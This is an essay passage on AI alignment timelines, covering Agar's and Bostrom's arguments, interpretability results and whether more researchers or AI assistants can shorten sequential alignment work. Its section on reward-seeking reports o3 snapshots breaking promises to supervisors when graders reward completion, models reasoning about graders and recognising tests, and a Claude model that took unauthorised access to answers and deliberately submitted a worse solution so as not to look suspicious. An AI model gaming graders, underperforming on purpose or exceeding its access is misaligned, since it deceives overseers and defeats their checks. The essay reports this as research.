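*Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar 2016) went much further. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, accepted that nobody had solved the control problem, but he expected existing research to lead to a solution, as with electric car batteries. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Engineers might not yet know how to build a battery that lasts 600, but they know roughly where the answer will come from, so city planners can reasonably choose sites for charging stations on the assumption that it will arrive. Agar contrasted this with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. Perhaps no law of physics forbids it, but no existing technology is heading that way, so it would be odd to start building cages. He wrote that the solution to the control problem "will come from progress in AI", so delaying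 AI would also delay the solution.

Agar reasoned that the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human *Jeopardy!* players in 2011, could give Christchurch as an answer but could not plan a trip there. Tasks that people find easy, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, had proved very hard for machines, so he expected the first autonomous AIs to be clumsy. A fault that made a floor-cleaning robot ram people would be easy to correct. If a medical system somehow acquired the goal of giving people cancer, the fault would become obvious when it began recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers would repair each fault and try again, much as parents correct a child, so the machines would behave well by the time they became capable.

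Agar also accused Bostrom of conflating two claims. Bostrom's scenarios support the claim that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity, but they do not show that progress in AI is likely to produce one. This is a fair point about the scenarios, but neither it nor the comparison with batteries settles whether the second claim is true. Engineers can measure battery range and had been increasing it for years, while alignment had no comparable measure in 2016. Agar's process also works only if a fault in a clumsy agent shows up in its behaviour and the repair still holds once the agent is capable. The pessimists particularly doubted that the repair would hold.

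He was wrong to expect programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code", because a trained neural network has no such lines. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted.

### Bostrom's safety windfall

Agar read *Superintelligence* as a call to delay AI until somebody had solved the control problem. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly once it exists.

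He starts by weighing two ways of dying. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so roughly 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that a failed one would kill everybody. Meanwhile safety work reduces the probability of failure by a fixed fraction each year. In the simplest version that includes timing, the best moment to launch is when the remaining probability of catastrophe, *p*, has fallen to

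*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* measures the speed of safety work: if the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). While *p* is above this level, another year of safety work gains more expected life than the year's deaths and delay cost. Starting from a 50% risk, the formula gives these results:

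| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting the longest makes sense when safety work progresses at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished.

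This version assumes that a year of safety work is equally useful whenever it happens, which Bostrom thinks is unrealistic. His fuller model has two phases. During Phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they do not know the final design and can test little, so he assumes moderate progress. Phase 2 begins when somebody has a system that is ready to deploy. Researchers can then examine the actual system, run it in confinement, look for ways it fails while slowly raising its abilities, and use it for safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting gains a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. After that the easy problems run out, and progress drops back to about its Phase 1 speed for several years before becoming very slow indefinitely.

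Under these assumptions, the best pause after AGI often lasts months or a few years. In some scenarios, it is worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner. The pause ends when safety work becomes too slow to justify more waiting. By the formula above, if the remaining risk is 20%, waiting is barely worthwhile while safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, but not once the rate drops to 5%.

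A short pause is best in this model because, for people alive today, the deaths during a longer pause would outweigh the further gain in safety. This does not mean that researchers could solve alignment in a short time. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so the best moment to launch can be one with a 19% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom chose this standpoint deliberately and left the one that includes people who might live in the future for later work. He notes that he had shown in 2003 that very long delays can be best if those people are counted.

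The windfall is also an assumption. Bostrom chose the length and speed of each phase because they seemed plausible, then calculated the pauses from them, so the calculation cannot be evidence that a windfall will come. In a variant of his model, he adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. These tests can help distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% one.

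### Why the interval might be short, or negative

This reply depends entirely on the time between learning what advanced AI is like and having a superintelligence. In an online exchange in 2022, Cotton-Barratt called that interval a key variable. He measured it from when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to AGI, and guessed that each doubling might be worth something like 0.5 to 1% of the value of the whole future. One commenter answered that each doubling would do harm, because the interval was very likely negative.

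Another participant, puzzled by this, asked whether it assumed time travel. The commenter meant that people would build a superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of. If the first one came out of a genetic algorithm, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, its makers would probably have no idea what parts it contained when it first existed. A third person asked whether people didn't already understand the basic design, a massive transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) trained with human feedback.

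They were using "understand" in two senses. A developer can know the method that produces a system without knowing how the system works, so developers can know how to build advanced AI long before it arrives but learn how it works only afterward. Ord's reply to nearsightedness needs only knowledge of the method, because that tells researchers which sort of system to study. Fixing a misaligned system may also require knowing how it works. Soares's imagined programmer from the future knew how to build the big neural net but not how it worked.

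Pessimists in the exchange also expected little time to work on alignment even after it became clear how to build advanced AI. Several groups tend to make the same discovery at once. AI researchers would probably publish most of the critical ideas before anyone thought of keeping them secret, computer security is poor, and excited people would persuade themselves that it was fine to continue. These are predictions about people and institutions, so a careful developer with a large lead could in principle avoid these problems.

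Cotton-Barratt, who is more hopeful than the pessimists, raises a further difficulty for the windfall in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024). He thinks the need for investment in safety, relative to investment in capabilities, will peak with mild to moderate superintelligence. He expects the need to be low for early AGI, because systems about as clever as people have few ways to threaten humanity's existence, and low again for strong superintelligence, because somewhat weaker machines will by then have worked out much of the general theory.

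AI may automate capabilities research before safety research, because capabilities researchers have clear scores to aim at, while good safety work may take a sort of philosophical judgement that is harder to score. If so, the system that researchers have in the laboratory may be less dangerous than its successor a few months later, and what they learn from it will help only if it also applies to the successor. Cotton-Barratt expects much of it to apply. He thinks a new paradigm could make particular methods obsolete but that some general habits of aligning systems would survive, though he says he is not very confident in this picture.

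### What researchers found inside real networks

Large neural networks have now been the leading paradigm long enough to test some of these expectations. Developers run data through a network and adjust its numbers until it works, rather than writing the behaviour they want, so people in the field often say that they grow AI systems rather than build them. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, compares this with steam engines, which people used long before they understood them. The comparison supports Ord and Agar in one way, because the attempt to explain the engine led to thermodynamics. But Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines.

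The corresponding science for neural networks is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal activity to learn how it produces its answers. Some of its results could hardly have come from theory. When researchers at Anthropic asked their model Claude to complete a rhyming couplet in 2025, they expected it to pick words one at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, they found that Claude had picked the possible rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line, and wrote the line to end on it.

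Progress in interpretability has been much less steady than knowing how advanced AI is built might suggest. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a surge of hope in 2023, when researchers began looking for meaningful combinations of neurons instead of single neurons with clear meanings. One combination they found in a tiny network of 512 neurons seemed to represent God. By 2024 and 2025 the hope had faded. Methods that worked on toy networks failed on real language models, and different teams who mapped the same model got different maps. The combination for God might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

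Then some researchers went back to single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's workings can be described as sparsely with its ordinary neurons as with sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding combinations of neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that networks had been fairly legible all along. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He divides each neuron into two poles, its positive and negative activity. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi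 K3.

Cammarata's most telling example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated ideas together arbitrarily, and Cammarata helped spread that interpretation. When he finally spent a few seconds asking what single thing the neuron might detect, he saw that it was a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames. In a language model, he found a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so its meanings look unrelated to someone who does not know how it developed.

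How much this helps with alignment is a separate question. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The review warns against reading such figures as a like-for-like improvement. Yudkowsky and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, were both sceptical. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, because a neuron for pointed objects, for example, might play a quite different role when it fires with others.

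Even on Cammarata's own account, the cat-and-car neuron does not fit the idea of a rapid windfall very well. Researchers had the whole network and could run it and inspect the neuron whenever they liked. That access made the discovery possible, but they still misread the neuron for years. However, Cammarata expects understanding to compound as each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, and he had modern AI tools to help him with GPT-2 XL. If he is right, the later years of such work will yield far more than the early ones, which would fit Ord's argument better than the pessimists'.

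### Reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of early theory more directly. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

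Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model was following its developers' wishes or seeking reward by changing what it believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about its developers' wishes should follow the leadership's preference in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader's.

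They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A late snapshot did so 87% and 9% of the time, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also drifted on average towards what the grader rewarded, more strongly on some evaluations than on others. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards what the grader rewarded from 33 points to 86.

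The snapshots are not the model that OpenAI released. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early snapshot more honest, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. Models can also recognise this kind of test. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

The pessimists anticipated the basic problem in MIRI's puzzle of the reward button. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, described a model that behaves well in training to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues use the Hubinger group's distinction between seeking reward for its own sake and seeking it as a means. The theorems about agents that trust their successors' proofs play no part in the experiment. The early writers' descriptions of how things could go wrong apply to neural networks much better than their attempts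 at a formal solution.

Theory could not have supplied the measurements, though, and it did not predict that models would often write out their thoughts about the grader in plain English. The two o3 snapshots did so in 30 to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring this out. Anthropic found another case in its model Claude Mythos, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

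Agar might say this is his process at work, since the developers caught a clumsy agent misbehaving and can now correct it. But the usual correction is to train the model on more varied cases, and that may not work here. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards in the new cases will score as well as an aligned one, so its score gives no basis for changing it. Training against bad behaviour may also teach the model more about what the grader rewards in particular situations without changing its underlying aim. From studying real systems, researchers now understand this problem better than they did in 2014, but they still have no reliable way to fix it.

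### How long the interval has been

If present methods lead to superintelligence, the participant who described AGI in 2022 as a massive transformer was roughly right about its basic design. Four years later, leading developers are still training large networks and adding ever more reinforcement learning. The interval, in the first sense of "understand", has then already lasted at least four years, much longer than a fast takeoff. Researchers have used that time to study the kind of systems they will probably have to align. The early pessimists gave little weight to the chance of such a long preview.

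In the second sense, the commenter who expected a negative interval has not yet been proven wrong. Cammarata's account of a largely legible network is two months old and preliminary, and nobody can yet reliably tell what a leading model is trying to do by inspecting it.

These four years have also mostly fallen in Bostrom's Phase 1, when progress is only moderate. The first two stages of his windfall would take somewhat more than a year after AGI arrives. He thinks the most attractive pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, because it needs no treaty and ends by itself. But he estimates the current lead at a few months.

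## Why more researchers might not replace years of sequential work

The early pessimists thought some alignment work had to happen in sequence. They therefore doubted that it would be enough for a developer with a newly built AGI to put ten thousand people on alignment for half a year, even though those people would do 5,000 researcher-years of work, far more than MIRI's small staff could have done in decades.

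### Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth

Yudkowsky set out this view in a 2013 post asking whether faster economic growth was good news. He had grown up believing that growth was a very large part of human welfare, and he still believed this for a world of steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on a race between Friendly AI and unfriendly AI. If Friendly AI lost, he thought the most likely reason would be the number of research steps that had to be done one after another to develop a strong enough theory of stable self-improvement.

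Friendly AI seemed to Eliezer Yudkowsky more mathematical and more dependent on insight than unfriendly AI. Developers could assemble unfriendly AI from many pieces, and it would probably benefit more from brute computing power. A richer world would employ more researchers and buy more computers, so he expected it to speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.

Let *D* again be the length of the longest chain in years and *n* the number of researchers, and let *P* be the rest of the work in researcher-years. If the rest of the work has to wait for the chain to finish, then

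calendar years needed = *D* + *P*/*n*.

If people can do the rest of the work while the chain is still going, the time falls towards the lower bound given earlier, which is the larger of *W*/*n* and *D*.

Adding researchers to both efforts could change whether safe or unsafe AI comes first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose safe AI needs 25 years of sequential work plus 1,000 researcher-years of divisible work, and 200 people work on it. Unsafe AI needs only 5 years of sequential work plus 30,000 researcher-years of divisible work, and 1,000 people work on it. Safe AI takes 25 + 5 = 30 years and unsafe AI takes 5 + 30 = 35, so safe AI comes first. If both workforces double, safe AI takes 27.5 years but unsafe AI takes only 20.

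One participant in the discussion objected that a slower economy would only delay both kinds of AI, unless it changed the share of work going to each. That would be right if neither project had steps that must be done in sequence, because halving both workforces would then double the time each project took without changing which finished first.

The argument holds only if unsafe AI requires a short chain of sequential steps, and the evidence since 2013 mostly supports Yudkowsky here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the company's progress as mostly incremental between paradigm-changing ideas, such as the transformer, that arrive years apart. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and their speed depends mostly on their tools and computing power. But this does not show that alignment requires a long chain.

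### Soares's thousand person-years

Soares put numbers on the argument in 2022. Some researchers were defending work that made AI more capable by saying it advanced alignment even further, but he thought most of it did more harm than good. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers could split 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, he wrote, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years are four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people help.

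The total depends heavily on whether the four chunks can run at the same time.

| | Divisible work alongside the chunks | Divisible work after the chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Four chunks side by side | 25 years | 30 years |
| Four chunks in sequence | 100 years | 105 years |

Soares evidently assumed that the sequential and divisible work would happen at the same time. He wrote that if AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is "a death sentence", even if the world gets all 900 person-years of divisible work in exchange. The sequential work would take 25 years, which fits within 26 years but not 24.

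The example shows how time can run out even when labour is plentiful, but it does not show that decades are too few. When Bostrom's book came out, the survey medians left about 25 to 35 years, and the version of the example in which the chunks run side by side needs 25 to 30. That lead time would fall well short only if the chunks had to run in sequence or took longer. By 2022, Soares himself expected a shorter lead time, since he said that "decades" lay beyond his median forecast.

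Soares relied on the history of science to estimate how long each chunk of sequential work would take. He thought that work like Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry was hard to produce unless a researcher withdrew for a handful of years to rework the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts. A later generation then learns enough of the technical machinery to understand the problem while still young enough to find a new approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, a large field could not fit them into five years. Soares called even 25 years fast for this, and said the figure reflected his optimism about what people can do in a rush.

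Quantum physics fits his account well. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg, who was born the following year, published the first version of quantum mechanics in 1925. But general relativity took Einstein about eight years, and Turing and Church answered the question in 1936, about eight years after it was stated precisely in 1928. The cases Ord knew of were even shorter. These cases make a chain of several years plausible and one of several decades possible, but they don't show how many rounds alignment needs.

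Soares thought some alignment work could be divided among many people. He could imagine a large group with good enough tools studying an artificial mind and working out what it was thinking. His rule of thumb was that work close to observing the behaviour of existing systems is easy to divide, while work that needs the right concepts is hard to divide. One reader pointed out that his historical examples were all mathematical or theoretical, and that engineering speeds up a great deal when a country at war puts more people on it. The reply was that engineers can divide a job once they know what it involves, and nobody yet knew what alignment involved, even in principle. The argument that alignment needs years of sequential work therefore depends on the premise that the right concepts are still missing. If Dewey was right that ordinary training methods can produce safe systems without a finished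 theory, most of the work looks like engineering, and hiring more researchers would help.

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers do not finish the work in a quarter of the time. Each capable newcomer with a vision of the problem tends to pursue a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes, for example, did little to speed each other up.

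That is a reasonable description of a young field, but it leaves out one benefit of adding researchers. If each direction has an independent 5% chance of being right, one researcher has a 5% chance of choosing a right one, while twenty researchers in different directions have a 64% chance that at least one of them does. Adding researchers therefore makes it more likely that someone starts in the right direction early, although the work in that direction still takes just as long.

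### Christiano's objection

Christiano attacked the growth argument within the original 2013 discussion. He thought it depended on five claims:

1. What matters most for the future is whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
3. The result depends mainly on whether a theory of stable goals is ready.
4. What makes that theory harder than work on unfriendly AI is mainly the length of its chain.
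5. A 1% rise in economic activity this year noticeably changes how much of the AI work happens in parallel.

He gave none of the five more than an even chance, and put the chance of all five together below 1%. Even if the whole story were true, he guessed, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future about 0.002% worse. He multiplied that by a 1% chance that the story was true and got 0.00002%. He expected the benefit from a lower risk of war to be several orders of magnitude larger.

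Yudkowsky answered much more confidently. He called the claim about timing irrelevant, which led to his remark about the eighty years. He also merged the two claims about theory into one.

| Claim, as Yudkowsky restated it | His odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| The future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI | 5:1 to 10:1 | 83% to 91% |
| Friendly AI contains insight-heavy problems that divide badly compared with the work on unfriendly AI | 2:1 to 4:1 | 67% to 80% |
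| Growth today affects the amount of AI work | 10:1 or better | 91% or more |

Multiplying these probabilities as if they were independent gives about 0.5 to 0.66. Yudkowsky would not have accepted this calculation, because he thought it made no sense to treat the claim about growth as separate from the claim about what the future depends on.

The two men disagreed about multiplying because they were asking different questions. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether growth made a good outcome even slightly more or less likely. A weak argument can settle that if nobody has a stronger one on the other side. He reduced his case to two points. Growth brings more resources to both Friendly and unfriendly AI, and there is more reason to think that Friendly AI work is harder to divide among researchers than to think that it is easier.

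Christiano wanted to compare the size of the effect with growth's other effects, so every extra requirement mattered. He expected growth to help in general because it speeds up what people are trying to do, and most people are trying to do good things. Ageing and natural disasters do not speed up with growth, and he expected wars and accidents to speed up less than growth does, so the world should suffer less from all of these before it reaches any given technology.

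A list of steps can make even an event that actually happened look improbable. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to distrust such lists. Christiano replied that most real events were improbable beforehand, as any winning lottery number is, so the low probability is not a mistake.

At Muehlhauser's request, someone searched the psychological literature for Yudkowsky's "unpacking fallacy" and found a slightly different effect. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had shown that people judge an event more probable when the ways it could happen are named. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Listing many ways growth could help, as Christiano does, could therefore inflate confidence that it will, just as listing the requirements of Yudkowsky's story could deflate confidence in it. The experiments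 do not show which way of asking gives better answers.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about takeoff. Yudkowsky assumed that one AI project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world, and that the state of alignment theory at that moment might then decide the outcome. Christiano thought a very fast leap was fairly unlikely. He also thought it ridiculous to suppose that having more people work on a dam would leave engineers understanding it less by the time it was built. But Yudkowsky worried that adding people would also speed up a rival AI project, and a dam has no such rival. He acknowledged that the debate had made him question his conclusion about growth, though he did not yet reject it.

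Yudkowsky's estimate of 67% to 80% for problems that divide badly is the important figure for the question of lead time. It does not measure whether the sequential work would take ten years or a hundred, so someone could accept the estimate and still expect thirty years to be enough.

### Whether institutions or wealth can shorten the chain

Another participant thought Yudkowsky had drawn the line between serial and parallel work too sharply. They argued that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that would otherwise have to happen in one head, and had helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. A researcher who can trust a colleague's published result can build on it without repeating the work, which removes delays between steps. Such trust helps less while people still disagree about what a good result would look like, as Dewey's reviewers and MIRI did.

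A further objection was that Friendly AI was then limited more by money than by time. Chip research had all the funds it could use, so extra wealth would speed it up very little, whereas hardly anyone was paying for Friendly AI. Soares's later numbers support this. MIRI's research team of three would have needed 300 years to do his 900 person-years of divisible work, so for a team that size the divisible work was the bottleneck. The sequential work would begin to limit progress only once the field had grown to dozens of people.

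One critic argued that Yudkowsky had the effect of economic growth backwards, and that growth is more like slowing down time than speeding it up. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several, and no successor has to learn the subject from scratch. Driverless cars and better coffee lids both leave people more time to think.

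In 2013, economic growth could not have sped up sequential research much. A theorist who adds an hour of work to an eight-hour day still needs about 22 years to finish a sequence of work that would otherwise take 25. The argument that growth speeds up this work is much stronger if growth produces machines that can do some of the thinking.

### How much AI researchers could speed up

Running more copies of an AI researcher raises *n* and leaves the chain as it was. An AI that thinks faster than a person, or makes a person faster, shortens the chain too. Let *s* be the speed-up, and split the chain into *C* years of thinking and *E* years of waiting that nobody can hurry, such as the time an experiment takes to run. Then

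calendar years needed = *E* + *C*/*s* + *P*/(*n* × *s*).

If 20 years of the chain in the 100-year version of Soares's example are spent waiting, a tenfold speed-up of the remaining work shortens the chain to 20 + 8 = 28 years, and no speed-up of that work can bring it below 20. The MIRI research fellow who imagined AIs thinking 1,200 times as fast as people was in effect assuming no waiting time (*E* = 0).

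Current estimates of the speed-up are far below tenfold. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, an independent AI evaluator, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Under every economic model Kwa used, coding agents alone had more than doubled what one researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. METR staff then worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, they found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them, and they attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. If every step took half as long, 100 years of sequential work would still take 50.

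In many forecasts, adding researchers speeds up progress much more. The model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates their effect on the speed of progress by raising the number of researchers to the power of 3/4. If ideas did not become harder to find, ten thousand times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast, and 25 years of research would take about nine days. Even when ideas do become harder to find, the model gives more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress in a decade. A note in the paper acknowledges that a growing AI workforce might do the most divisible tasks first, leaving tasks that are increasingly hard to divide.

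In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that such models cannot be right about very large workforces. Suppose a robot factory wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

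Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, calls such aids "parallelization technology". Peer review, as the participant described it in 2013, would be an early example, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents is a recent one.

How much an AI workforce can achieve depends on how fast these aids improve. If they keep up with the growth of the workforce, the usual forecasts of an explosion in AI research hold. If they lag behind the workforce but outpace technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not know which is true and says that hardly anyone has studied it. One could find out by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing at what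 size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of education. But copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suspects that Einstein and Bohr advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Copies may all work in the same direction, and if it is wrong, more copies will only repeat the mistake. This is nearly the opposite of Soares's complaint about stacking, which is that human alignment researchers work in different directions. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied. New models also arrive every few months, so a field that needs new thinkers might not have to wait 25 years for each generation, provided the new models don't just learn the old concepts from the same books.

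### Checking proofs and finding concepts

Mathematics provides the best evidence so far on whether AI can shorten a chain of insights. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly alone, before he announced a proof in 1993, and he needed another year to repair a gap in it. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof that a computer can check. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days to finish a job that people had expected to take years, and that they proved 30,300 theorems along the way.

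Their speed came largely from dividing the work. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes the platform that two of its members and two colleagues built for the job. The platform holds the mathematical statements in a single tree and tracks which depend on which, so that people and agents can prove many of them at once. This works because a mathematician can use a statement before anybody has proved it. Once all the statements exist, thousands of logically dependent steps can be proved in almost any order. Finding the right statements had been the slow part, and human mathematicians had already done most of it. The Next Web reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

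The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, is a harder case for the pessimists because there was no human proof to copy. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with Claude. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It adds that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

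Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains the new mathematics that Tao had in mind. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the full proof had "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was deep new theory and how much came from existing techniques.

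Whether Claude built new theory or combined known techniques, we should be less sure that hard problems need decades of consecutive thought. In the first case, the theory took weeks. In the second, the ideas people were waiting for already existed, and people had overestimated how many steps remained.

But Claude had two advantages that an alignment researcher lacks. Riemann stated his hypothesis exactly in 1859, and the proof checker Lean can test every step towards it. The mathematicians who verified the proof could also confirm that the statement at the end of the 17 million lines of code was Riemann's. Alignment has no equivalent statement, so a machine can't start searching for a proof that "this system will do what people want" until somebody defines what that means for a system whose model of the world keeps changing, which is the difficulty in Soares's diamond example.

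AI may also learn to supply definitions. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist who is temporarily leaving mathematics to work at Google DeepMind, expects AI to propose conjectures and insightful definitions within the next few years, according to the mathematics magazine Plus (2026). If he is right, AI would start to shorten the part of the sequential work that worried the pessimists most.

People would still have to understand the results well enough to rely on them. Claude's account of the Riemann proof in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". They may need months or years to find out. That delay does no harm for a theorem about prime numbers, but if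 developers had to understand one safety result before they could choose the next question, their reading time would add to the sequential work, and faster machines would not shorten it.

AI has also done some alignment research directly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

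The method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized production models, and humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result therefore shows that AI can do very well at the part of alignment research that can be split among many researchers, once somebody has set a measurable goal, but Soares already expected that part to be easy to staff.

Choosing which problems to pursue remains the weak point. Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgement here, though it has some evidence of improvement on smaller decisions. Its researchers took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a person had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the person's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of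 April 2026. The researchers picked only moments when the person had chosen badly, so the figures show progress between models but don't show that Claude has better judgement than people. Choosing the next step in debugging is also a much smaller task than developing a new concept of what alignment means.

By August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI leads on this scale when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the top level, an AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. Claude had not reached that level in any area that Anthropic measured. So even where AI leads, people still supply the prompt,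 and that may be the part that takes longest when researchers are confused about the problem.

### The same labour speeds up capabilities

Even if AI eventually shortens the whole chain, the optimist still has to show that alignment would finish first. If alignment needs another 30 years at human speed and dangerous AI needs another five, a tenfold speed-up of both gives three years for alignment and six months for dangerous AI. To change the order, AI would have to speed up alignment more than six times as much as capabilities, or people would have to hold capabilities back while alignment caught up.

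Capabilities research seems likely to get the larger speed-up at first because, as Cotton-Barratt argued, it has clear scores to aim at. The experiment on weak supervisors shows that some safety problems can have clear scores too. Trammell's limits apply to capabilities research as well, so if they are severe, dangerous AI would arrive later than the forecasts of an explosion suggest. In that case the pessimists would be right that a huge workforce cannot replace time, but partly wrong about how little time there would be after AGI.

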